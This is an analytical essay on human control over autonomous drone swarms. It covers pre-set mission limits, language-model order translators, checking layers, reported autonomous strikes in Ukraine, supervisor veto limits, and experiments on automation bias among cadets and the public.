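Atlas has the largest claimed group of drones. Each launch vehicle carries 48, and one operator in a command vehicle can reportedly control 96. In March 2026, Chinese state television showed the system picking out a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets and attacking it. SlashGear points out that all the public information about Atlas comes from state media and experts with ties to the state. A test range with three targets and no jamming would also be far easier than a battlefield. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports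 that even China Electronics Technology Group, the state company whose logo appears on the launcher, warned in a September article that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

The number of drones in a group is a poor guide to how much they coordinate with each other. In August 2026 the American company Cummings Aerospace flew two Hellhound attack drones from one handheld controller. Each followed its own pre-programmed route, and neither reacted to the other, according to UA.News' *Cummings Aerospace demonstrates control of two Hellhound S3 drones from one controller*. Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, used roughly 100 drones. The Lieber Institute notes that each reportedly had its own pilot, so people coordinated the drones.

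| Case | Drones | How the drones adjusted to one another |
|---|---|---|
| Hellhound test | 2 | They didn't |
| Swarmer's first reported success | 3 | Two bombers engaged what the scout found |
| Service Academies Swarm Challenge | Up to 25 a team | Shared division of targets, for teams that chose it |
| Atlas | Up to 96, by Chinese accounts | Shared information and adjusted positions, by Chinese accounts |
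| Spider's Web | About 100 | They didn't, if each had its own pilot |
| Ukrainian strikes in March 2026 | 300 to 400, by Russian accounts | Unknown |

The strikes in the last row hit a narrow part of the front on or shortly before 13 March 2026, reached targets up to 20 km behind it and, according to Russian military commentators, allowed Ukrainian troops to advance quickly. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but several hundred pilots following a well-planned schedule could have produced the same effect, and an observer on the ground could hardly tell the difference. It would be clearer evidence of a swarm if a drone changed course to attack the target of another drone that had just been shot down.

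## What people decide before the engagement begins

A swarm can divide targets among its drones within seconds because people have already decided what counts as a target, where the drones may look for it and when they must stop. Armed forces call the purpose behind an order the commander's intent. Software can't act on a purpose, so the staff turns it into pre-set limits. These typically specify an area, a time window, target types, a minimum confidence score, a maximum number of engagements, conditions for aborting an attack, and a rule for lost contact.

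### From an order to settings

In a hypothetical mission, a brigade's engineers need until 3:30 a.m. to finish a bridge, and enemy tanks could reach them along a forest road. The commander orders the staff to keep enemy armour off the road until the bridge is finished, and to stay clear of a nearby village. The staff has six attack drones that can search for vehicles by themselves.

| Limit | Setting | What the setting leaves out |
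|---|---|---|
| Area | A strip 6 km long and 500 m wide along the road | Tanks that drive through the forest instead |
| Time window | 02:00 to 03:30 | The engineers may finish early or late |
| Target types | Tanks and armoured troop carriers | A troop carrier may be serving as an ambulance |
| Minimum confidence | 0.9 | Wrong identifications with high scores |
| Engagements | Six at most | Which six vehicles matter most |
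| Abort | A person or civilian car appears within 100 m of the target | People under trees or roofs |
| Lost contact | Finish an attack already begun, start no new one, fly home | Whether the commander would now want more attacks, or none |

The boundary of the area has to leave a margin for navigation errors. If jamming blocks satellite navigation, a drone has to estimate its position by other means, and the error may grow with distance. If the error is 2% of the distance flown, a drone that has flown 10 km could be 200 m from its estimated position. If the boundary is 150 m from the village, the drone could then attack inside the village.

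The commander based the time window on the completion of the bridge, but the drones can only track the time. If the engineers finish at 02:50, the drones may go on attacking for 40 minutes after the mission has stopped being necessary.

When people set the confidence threshold, they also decide how much risk to impose on civilians. Suppose the strip holds 30 armoured vehicles and 200 other objects, such as parked cars, tractors and wrecks. At a threshold of 0.7, the network flags 95% of the armoured vehicles and 1% of the others. At 0.9, it flags 80% and 0.1%. If the drones attack six of the flagged objects at random, the lower threshold leads to one wrong attack every two or three missions, and the higher one to about one every 20. But the higher threshold also makes the network miss one armoured vehicle in five instead of one in 20.

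The area, the time window and the number of engagements limit the damage even if the network misidentifies everything, as long as the drones' clocks and navigation work. At worst, six drones hit six wrong vehicles on that road before 03:30. The target types and the confidence threshold cannot guarantee such a limit, because both depend on the network.

Because the enemy can jam communications, the rule for what drones do when they lose contact is one of the most important settings. If they always fly home, the enemy can end the mission with a jammer. If they always carry on, jamming prevents the person supervising them from stopping an attack. The compromise in the table avoids unsupervised attacks but lets some tanks escape.

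### What no setting can express

The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose a drone finds a tank parked beside a farmhouse. The abort rule doesn't stop the attack, because the drone's camera can't see whether anyone is inside the house. A rule against attacking within 100 m of any building would also protect empty barns, and enemy crews would soon learn to park beside them. Either rule may be useful, but neither involves comparing the expected harm to civilians with the military advantage.

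The advantage also changes by the minute. At 02:10, a tank driving towards the river could kill the engineers and cut off the brigade. At 03:25, with the bridge almost finished and the tank facing the other way, destroying it would gain little, so the same risk to the family might be excessive. A programmer could assign numbers to the advantage and the risk, as designers do when they assign values to targets, but whoever chose the numbers would be making the judgement hours earlier, without having seen the farmhouse.

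### Language models as translators

An operator with dozens of drones doesn't have time to write such settings for each one. Some researchers therefore use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn ordinary sentences into tasks for a group of drones. *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system for civilian work, such as surveillance, inspection and emergency response. It has no weapons, but it divides the work much as a military system might.

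A person gives an instruction such as "Follow the red car". The model converts it into a position for each drone and a short summary of the intent, which it stores. The summary also assigns the task to a type: stay at fixed places, track something that moves, or search a region. At regular intervals, the model compares the drones' actual positions with the summary and issues new positions if they no longer fit. Between these checks, the drones steer themselves without the model. Each one adds up its errors relative to its neighbours:

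correction = sum over neighbours of (actual offset − intended offset)

If a neighbour should be 20 m ahead and is 26 m ahead, the drone moves forward to close the 6 m gap.

The regular checks address a weakness of earlier systems, most of which translated an order once and then carried it out to the end, even though coordinates for a moving car are out of date within seconds. Zhang and colleagues also warn that in a group, a small error in the instructions can grow into a large collective failure.

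They prove that the drones stay close to the positions the model has set, under assumptions such as limited wind and an unchanging set of neighbours between checks:

error after time t ≤ e^(−λt) × starting error + (w/λ) × (1 − e^(−λt))

Here λ is the rate at which the group corrects its error, and w is the largest disturbance. With a starting error of 10 m, λ of 0.5 per second and w of 1 m/s, the error is at most 3.1 m after four seconds, and this bound approaches 2 m over time.

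This guarantee covers how accurately the drones fly, not whether the model translates the order correctly. To bound the total error, Zhang and colleagues have to assume an upper limit on the model's translation error, and if that error exceeds the tolerance, accurate flying can't make up for it. If the model picks the wrong red car, the drones will form up accurately around that car. The regular checks may also miss the mistake, because the model compares the drones with its own summary of the order, and drones that follow a wrong summary perfectly will pass.

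When a group of tracked objects splits up, the software decides again what the drones should follow, for instance by choosing the nearest object. This is convenient for a camera drone but would be risky in a weapon, because an armed drone would be selecting a new target, much like the swarm in Just Security's example that arrives to find a tank formation scattered. Zhang and colleagues want the person to step in only for major changes and leave minor ones to the model, so in a military version someone would have to decide beforehand which changes count as minor.

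*HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal way to command a fleet, without a language model. While the robots are working, the operator can ask the software to add a mission, cancel one, change a deadline or priority, or move particular robots to another mission. The operator also approves the teams that the software forms. In one simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks with 450 subtasks. The system is intended for disaster relief, although one of the researchers works at China's National University of Defense Technology.

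HECTOR expresses missions in temporal logic, a mathematical notation for statements about the order of events, such as "eventually visit region A and then always avoid region B". Each sentence in this notation has one meaning, and a computer can check whether a plan satisfies it. A spoken order such as "stay clear of the village" is ambiguous because it doesn't give a distance. A language model that translated spoken orders into temporal logic would have to prompt the commander for the distance or fill one in. Either way, an officer could read the number in the formula and correct it before launch. A drawback of the notation is that the structure the computer builds from a formula can grow extremely fast as the formula gets longer.

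### What a checking layer can refuse

Because a translator can make mistakes, designers may add separate software or circuits that block certain commands, whether a person or a machine issued them. Borghoff and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation of two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a coast against an intruding drone.

Their system treats an object as a candidate target only if radar and radio readings agree within three seconds. A camera must then confirm it, also within three seconds. Finally, a person has to authorise a response to that particular object, and the authorisation expires after 15 seconds. In 60 runs with conflicting or outdated evidence, or no authorisation, the system never released a mission.

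A second check on each vehicle covers only physical danger, such as an obstacle that is too close or a nearly empty battery. The researchers sent forged missions and also simulated software that an attacker had taken over. The veto prevented no collisions when the corrupted software was responsible for obeying it, but prevented all of them when an independent gate stood between that software and the autopilot. A limit on area or time presumably needs the same independence, because a drone whose planning software has failed may also exceed a limit stored in that software.

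The simulation also exposed two gaps. The system stamps a confirmed threat with the current time, so camera evidence that is already two seconds old counts as fresh for another ten seconds. Each authorisation also lasts 15 seconds, and the system can release several missions against the same object in that time without further approval.

In the bridge mission, a checking layer could block an attack outside the strip, after 03:30, on a seventh vehicle, or on a target whose score had dropped. It couldn't block the attack on the tank beside the farmhouse, because the location, time, target type and score would all pass its checks.

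### How a group's readings become an action

In an article for the Lieber Institute, Burak Oktenli, who writes on the governance of autonomous systems, distinguishes three ways to combine individual drones' readings into an attack.

Before an engagement, the early Ukrainian teams set a unanimity rule, under which the group attacks only when every drone's reading passes that drone's own threshold. The teams also recorded each human confirmation, so an investigator can trace who approved what.

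Some operations succeed if enough drones get through, and the planners accept the loss of the rest. Suppose ten drones each have a 30% chance of reaching a target and the plan needs three hits. The chance of success is 62%, and on average seven drones fail. A commander can approve those odds without knowing which drones will fail or where they will come down. Oktenli argues that responsibility then spreads over the whole group, because no one can tell from a single drone's behaviour whether the operation was lawful.

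In a swarm with a leader, one drone coordinates and the others follow. The decision is easy to locate, but if an enemy misleads the leader, every follower repeats the error. The important human decision is how to configure the leader, and Oktenli asks whether whoever chose the settings understood what the followers would do.

He concludes that when designers choose the rule for combining the drones' votes, they also fix where a human decides, and that a commander can't later find a decision the design never required. His advice to settle this before a system flies is sound, but the combining rule alone isn't enough. A group can require unanimity without any person approving the attack if software checks each drone's threshold. The June 2025 attack on Russian airfields could succeed despite many losses, yet each drone reportedly had its own pilot. An investigator would need to know both the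 rule and who or what supplied each vote.

### A demonstration in Sweden

In January 2026, a Swedish drone searched an area, ranked the objects it detected, flew to the highest-ranked one and dropped an explosive on it. The arms company BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone, and the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems supplied the recognition software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the search took about 200 seconds, the whole mission took less than 320, and the drone needed no radio link.

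People had set the mission to attack an armoured engineering vehicle, and someone pressed a button to start it. A pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn. The headline is accurate if "target" means the particular object in the camera image. The organisers had chosen the kind of target, and they presumably knew that one was there.

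The demonstration is good evidence that a small drone can carry out such an order on its own computer. It gives little evidence of how well the limits would work in war, because nobody has reported how many civilian vehicles or decoys the drone had to reject as targets. Jamming would also remove the safeguard of a standby pilot. The NATO connection is modest. An alliance programme gave Scaleout €100,000, training and access to test sites, and no army had ordered the system by September 2026.

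### The report from Chasiv Yar

Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly operated under much looser limits when they killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The British magazine New Scientist published the report on 10 June 2026. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), an Oxford Internet Institute notice that repeats the article's headline, confirms the date. Many outlets retold the story, but they all rely on one source, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center and described the test at a press event at the Ukrainian embassy in London.

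According to Watson's *Ukraine*, a Swiss news article, Kokhanovskyy said that his company supplied the technology to a Ukrainian unit he didn't name, and that he wasn't present when the unit used it. The quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to what he called Terminator mode, in which they attacked whatever they detected in a given area. They sent back no video, and nobody could call them off. Drones with human pilots later found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

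The Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed the test, and the military didn't answer New Scientist's questions. The news site Glavcom reports that the defence ministry prohibits full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy said this rule was why nobody had repeated the test on a larger scale, and that officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it. A Ukrainian major at the same event, who had no part in the test, said his unit always keeps an operator in control.

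Small differences between the retellings make the evidence look firmer than it is. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two deaths and says a manufacturer "confirmed" them, though it adds "if true". Glavcom dates the test both to Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive and to two years before the report. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls the ten drones a small swarm, but none of the accounts describes them exchanging information.

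It is plausible that a test took place. The technology existed, and Kokhanovskyy told the story at an official event even though it fits poorly with the government's position. The result is much less certain. Bodies and a burnt-out truck are common at the front, and without video nobody can rule out artillery or a piloted drone as the cause. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones, and a looser rule might help his business.

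| Limit | Swedish demonstration | Chasiv Yar, by Kokhanovskyy's account |
|---|---|---|
| Area | On a map drawn by a person | A section of the front |
| Target type | An armoured engineering vehicle | Anything the drones detected |
| Time | Under 320 seconds in all | Ten minutes' flight, then a search of unknown length |
| Engagements | One | Ten, if each drone could attack once |
| Minimum confidence | Not published | Not published |
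| Way to stop it | A pilot on standby | None |

If the account is true, nearly all the human control at Chasiv Yar lay in choosing the area and the moment. Watson doubts that the drones could tell friend from enemy. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying an Ars Technica article, points out that such an attack needs careful planning and still risks hitting friendly troops or civilians. Someone had to be sure that only enemy soldiers would be in the area until the last drone had attacked.

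### Are limits set beforehand enough?

People who consider such limits sufficient compare the drones with older weapons. A gunner who fires a howitzer can't call back the shell, and a barrage kills whoever is in the area. Few would say that the gunner or his commander lacked control. A drone that attacks only tanks is more selective than a barrage, since it spares a farmer crossing the field. Oktenli agrees that the law binds a commander who uses a swarm exactly as it binds one who orders an artillery strike.

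Critics answer that the situation can change after launch. How much it changes depends on the delay. A howitzer shell may fly for 40 seconds, long enough for a person on foot to cover about 55 m and a car at 50 km/h about 550 m. The car could travel 4.4 km in the 320 seconds of the Swedish mission, and could arrive from another town in the 90 minutes of the bridge mission. A commander who orders a barrage on an area under observation knows roughly who will be there when the shells land, while one who releases a searching drone knows this only for the first minutes of its flight.

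The critics' other objection is that the weapon chooses whom it hits. In a barrage, the commander picks the place, and the shells land there whoever is present. With a searching drone, he approves a description, and the software decides which objects fit it. Richard Moyes of the disarmament group Article 36, whom Oktenli cites, says that human decision-making loses its meaning if people don't know how the system reached a decision or how current its information was. The landmine may be a closer comparison than the barrage, since it also waits in an area for something that fits its trigger. Most states have banned mines designed to kill people, largely because they explode no matter who steps on them.

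A Russian attack in July 2026 shows that both sides of this argument can overlook simpler failures. Operators sent a drone towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, selected the target on the final approach. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing three civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

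The evidence is stronger than for Chasiv Yar, because investigators examined wreckage and found that this type of drone carried a computer but no antenna for remote control. People chose a petrol station in a city as the target, and the drone crashed on the way to it, so the deaths don't fit the usual picture of a machine picking the wrong victim. Letting a person veto the choice of propane tank would not have saved anyone unless that person had also called off the flight.

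Limits set beforehand can therefore provide enough control when whoever sets them can foresee nearly everything the weapon might hit and would accept an attack on each of those things. A gun that fires at missiles over open sea usually meets that condition. The Swedish drone, which operated over prepared ground for five minutes, probably met it too. An order to attack anything in an area meets it only if the area holds nothing but enemy fighters, and even then the drones can't recognise a surrender.

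The bridge mission meets the condition for tanks on the open road but not for the one beside the farmhouse. The staff could come closer to meeting it there by launching one drone every 15 minutes, each with a 15-minute window, after an officer has looked at fresh pictures of the road. This would need no radio link to the drones in flight. But six drones could then no longer attack together, which matters if the tanks all come at once.

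## What a human supervisor can do during the engagement

Pre-set limits can't cover every situation a weapon may encounter, so armed forces often add a person who watches it and can intervene. A person in the loop must approve an action before the weapon takes it, while a person on the loop can veto it. Either person may have the formal right to intervene but no practical chance to use it well. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of drone swarms in disaster response, that operators may remain formally responsible for a system after losing the practical means to interrupt it or disagree with it.

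### What a real veto needs

A useful veto needs time, information that the machine doesn't already hold, attention, a working link, and the authority to refuse.

Suppose a radar detects 30 attack drones 1 km from a base. At 40 m/s, they arrive within 25 seconds. If the supervisor needs 3 seconds to confirm each target, he can confirm eight before they arrive. If an interceptor then needs 5 seconds to reach its drone, he has only 20 seconds to confirm targets, which is enough for six.

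The rule determines what happens to the 22 drones he never checks. If the defence needs his approval to fire, it doesn't shoot at them and they hit the base. If it fires unless he vetoes, it shoots at all 30, although he has looked at only eight. If one of the 30 is a friendly drone flying home and he checks them in random order, there is a 27% chance that he looks at it.

A supervisor checking all 30 drones in 25 seconds would have 0.8 seconds for each, little more than it takes to press a button. Checking them all properly takes one supervisor 90 seconds, so the base would need four supervisors with separate lists, or a radar that detects the drones 3.6 km away.

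Extra information matters because a reviewer who sees only the image the recognition software analysed can catch only the errors visible in it. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and six of those ten look right in the image. Even a perfect reviewer could stop only four wrong attacks. To stop the other six, the reviewer would need other information, such as where friendly vehicles are or that a neighbouring unit has just lost contact with a drone. Longo adds that what operators see has already been filtered, combined, scored and ranked, so the designers of the display have partly decided what operators can notice.

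People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The link has to carry a current picture to the supervisor and his order back to the weapon. CSIS's interviewees described a video delay of two to three seconds. A drone flying at 20 m/s travels 40 to 60 m in that time, so the supervisor may veto an attack that has just ended.

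An operator's authority depends partly on paperwork, because an operator who has to justify every refusal but no approval has a reason to approve. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures could also instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The senior officers who wrote the procedures would be at fault for the resulting errors, even though a junior operator pressed the button.

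The paper applies a similar argument to Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. It says that early reports that operators had only seconds for each decision were probably incorrect, and that the software's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, commanders made the most important decision about error before any reviewer saw a name.

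All five conditions have to hold in the same engagement. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together 33% of the time. In war they are likely to fail together, because an enemy who launches a mass attack also has good reason to jam the link.

### Long watches and sudden decisions

Air-defence crews may watch for weeks without firing and then have seconds to judge whether the computer is right. Hawley, the army psychologist who worked on Patriot, has long argued that people are badly suited to this job. Their attention drifts when nothing happens, and they come to trust a machine that is nearly always right. When it makes a mistake, they have to work out what it is doing before they can correct it.

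Hawley also criticises training that consists mostly of drills. A crew can learn to carry out each step quickly without learning how the system classifies objects or when it is likely to be wrong, which they need to know to refuse a recommendation. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) cite his work in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* when they attribute Patriot's 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automated settings.

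Hawley's evidence comes from decades of work with one weapon and from investigations of its failures. It explains how supervision can break down, but it can't show how often crews miss an error. Experiments support one part of his account. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a machine more accurate can therefore lead its supervisor to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, though the combination may still be safer overall.

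### How many robots one person can manage

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can supervise adequately the fan-out. The usual estimate is

fan-out = N / I + 1

N is how long a robot can operate before it needs help, and I is how long a person takes to help it. If a drone can fly by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the fan-out (the number of drones one operator can handle) is 60/10 + 1 = 7. While the operator helps one drone, the other six fly by themselves, and the next one needs help just as the operator becomes free.

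Real drones need help at irregular intervals. If both times vary at random around the same averages, a standard queueing calculation for seven drones gives an average wait of 16 seconds before the operator can start to help. On average, one or two drones are waiting, and the operator is busy 81% of the time.

The estimate is even less accurate when one event affects the whole group. If all seven drones are jammed at the same time, the last one waits a minute for the operator. If a drone loses its target after waiting more than 20 seconds, the operator can help only three of the seven in time. Saturation attacks are designed to create this situation, so a fan-out measured in quiet conditions is a poor guide to how many engagements a person can supervise during an attack.

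Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the number of robots one person can supervise also depends on the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour, so no single figure applies to all swarms. They tested a different difficulty, changes in swarm size. In two online studies with 34 participants in total, each person watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant had to name its colour and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7.

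Adding or removing two drones between clips hardly affected accuracy. Participants were less accurate when the swarm had just grown by eight than when they had already been watching a swarm of that size, and more accurate when it had just shrunk by eight. They described the large increases as stressful, and some said they panicked. This suggests that a sudden wave of drones is harder to supervise than the same number arriving gradually. But the sample was small, the participants were not trained operators, and software could easily report a missing drone. Hunt and colleagues say that operators would spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems.

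### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known field evidence comes from the November 2021 final exercise of OFFSET, the Pentagon's programme on urban swarms. A team led by Raytheon BBN sent small drones and wheeled robots through a training town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the commander's workload and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

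The commander stood in a room without a view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. He rarely steered individual robots. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, and he started each phase with one command. He could also order a group task, such as surveying a building, and let the software choose suitable robots nearby. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, a podcast interview, Adams compared this to a quarterback picking a prepared play and adjusting it to the situation.

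The busiest shift with a single commander was on 16 November, when visitors came to watch. The team had 91 real vehicles ready, and the commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, which looked almost the same on his display. He used 103 different vehicles over the whole shift, so the "100" in the title includes simulated ones.

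Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software converted these measurements into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Over 12 shifts, the average score was 47, and about 3% of the 12,181 usable scores showed overload. During the 35 minutes with visitors, the share rose to 16%.

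The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came on a windy day when the radio network kept failing while the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles, and it had little to do with the size of the swarm. One commander also recalled being at his limit when he had to pick robots one by one because he couldn't trust the software to choose them. The software might have launched real drones beside the safety crew instead of simulated ones. He said the team was "flying blind" on another occasion, when the positions on the display were at least half a minute old. A drone flying at 20 m/s covers 600 m in that time.

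These results show that one skilled person can keep a large group of robots busy for hours, with a manageable workload most of the time. They are weaker evidence about human control over attacks. The only two commanders had both helped to develop the system for years. The targets were printed tags that a camera could read like a barcode, so the commanders didn't have to judge whether the software had mistaken a civilian for a fighter. Adams and colleagues measured effort but did not measure how many bad decisions a commander would have caught.

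The workload measurements have gaps too. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers could not measure visual workload, which was probably a large part of the job. They instead used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter also failed repeatedly.

Low effort can be a sign that a person is deciding little. Adams said in the interview that starting a mission plan hardly changed the workload, because the commander only pressed a button. One commander remembered being very anxious at those moments, even though he wasn't doing much, because a wrong command could have serious consequences.

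Other people ran the software that passed on the supervisor's orders, watched for accidents and changed batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how the other team in the programme divided the human work into five roles. These included a commander who followed the situation without directing the swarm, an operator who directed it, and an engineer who looked after the network and the individual robots.

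### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn tested it on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings, the wing tips and the tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They did five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

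In most rounds, the participant then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The likelihood of changing it after AI advice was about 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with some background, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

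However, a changed answer was not necessarily an error, because the advice was often right. Participants also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing can reasonably follow an adviser described as well tested. The study is therefore better evidence of who listens to AI than of how often it would mislead a competent operator.

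Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they looked separately at the AI's wrong advice in the easier rounds, where a careful person could have spotted the error.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
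|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted for other differences | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The paper also gives lower rates of 3.9% and 9.0%, but these are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. Even the rates in the table probably understate how persuasive wrong advice was, because they seem to include rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong and the AI merely agreed with it. If people's first answers were right as often as during practice, wrong advice changed about 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

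Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the description made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. A good supervisor should respond to evidence of testing as the cadets did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they can't prove it because the academy selects its students, the cadets knew more about AI, and chatbots became common in the three years between the two surveys.

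The paper reports a second problem, algorithm aversion (rejecting good advice from a machine), at a rate of about 45% in both groups. That figure is hard to interpret because the number of rounds suggests that it includes people who gave the right answer at once and had no reason to change it.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It is uncertain how well the results carry over to combat, and there are reasons to expect more bias there. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a weapon's display usually shows the operator a target the software has already marked. The test lasted minutes rather than a night shift, and the AI was wrong often enough to keep people alert. The test also couldn't measure errors in which people overlook something because the machine didn't warn them.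 On the other hand, a trained operator should know the targets and the system far better than a student who has just learned three features of an aircraft.

### Ways to improve supervision

Designers have several ways to help the supervisor of the base with 30 approaching drones.

| Remedy | Effect on the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approving groups | Five groups of six take 15 seconds | Group orders kept workload manageable in the exercise that Adams and colleagues studied |
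| Alerts by exception | Five doubtful drones take 15 seconds | Mostly reasoning from how recognition software fails |
| Training with deliberate machine errors | Saves no time, but may make each check better | Indirect, from experiments with automation of varying accuracy |
| Built-in delays | None, because the attack is too urgent | Indirect, from experiments under time pressure |

Approving tracks in groups saves time, but the supervisor can miss an object that doesn't belong. If 2% of the tracks are wrong, a group of six contains at least one error 11% of the time, and a group of 30 does 45% of the time. Group approval is safest when a person can verify a fact about the whole group, for example that all six drones took off from enemy territory minutes earlier. The disaster-relief software of Wang and colleagues also relies on group approval, but there a wrong team member only wastes time.

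With alerts by exception, the software directs the supervisor's attention to doubtful cases. Suppose it flags five of the 30 drones and the friendly one is among them. A supervisor who resisted wrong advice as well as the cadets did would save it about 92% of the time, compared with 24% if he checked drones in random order. If the software misidentifies the friendly drone with high confidence, it won't flag the drone and the supervisor can't save it.

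Training with deliberate errors addresses the boredom that Hawley describes. An operator who reviews 50 proposals a day from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 will encounter an error about every 20 days. If instructors make 2% of the proposals in a simulator wrong, the operator will encounter about one a day. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests this should help, but it concerns machines whose accuracy varied, not weapon crews trained with planted errors. Planting errors during real operations would be dangerous unless another safeguard kept the weapon from acting on them.

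Delays are practical for reviewing target lists at headquarters and for attacks on things that can't move. The software could block approval for the first two minutes, or until the reviewer has opened a second source of information. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. This fits the idea that time pressure makes people rely on advice, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear. Even with a delay, a reviewer can wait out the two minutes without checking the target.

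Commanders will be tempted to leave such delays out. Kahn and colleagues report that the Maven Smart System, American software that combines data and helps identify targets, let a unit of 20 people match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Commanders who use all the time saved to attack more targets will have no extra time for checking.

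The reviewer can also decide before seeing the machine's answer. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations were less reliable, because very simple or very demanding ones can increase misplaced trust. Judging independently takes longer than confirming an answer, so this works for a building on a target list but not for 30 drones.

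Software could also take over work when sensors show that the operator is overloaded. *SAHRTA* (2020) describes an experiment in which such a system lowered the estimated workload of overloaded people, except for physical effort. In a weapon, the system might take over decisions to fire when the situation was most confusing. It would be safer for the software to handle battery changes and route planning and leave decisions about targets to the supervisor.

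### Added value or absorbed blame

One reason to keep a supervisor is that people know things the machine doesn't. Another is that most people can resist bad advice when they have a fair chance to check it. A supervisor can also be useful without judging any single shot in time. Suppose the 30 drones are a friendly swarm that the software has mistaken for hostile, and the defence fires at them at an even rate. If the supervisor notices after five seconds and switches the system off, he loses six drones and saves 24. This takes one decision instead of 30, and requires an off switch that works at once.

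The opposing view is that the supervisor mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. Longo uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, even if designers and commanders left him little control. In the example, the official record would list one person as the supervisor of 30 engagements, 22 of which he never saw.

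Blame can also distort a supervisor's decisions. Kahn and colleagues note that psychologists have found people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action with the same result. If a supervisor has a veto, letting the machine fire counts as inaction, so he may be blamed less for allowing a mistaken shot than for stopping the machine and letting a missile through. Leaving the machine alone is then safer for his career. If the weapon needs his approval to fire, approving is the action, and the same tendency favours refusing. This is an inference from general psychology, not a finding about weapon crews, but it suggests that the choice between approval and veto affects judgement as well as speed.

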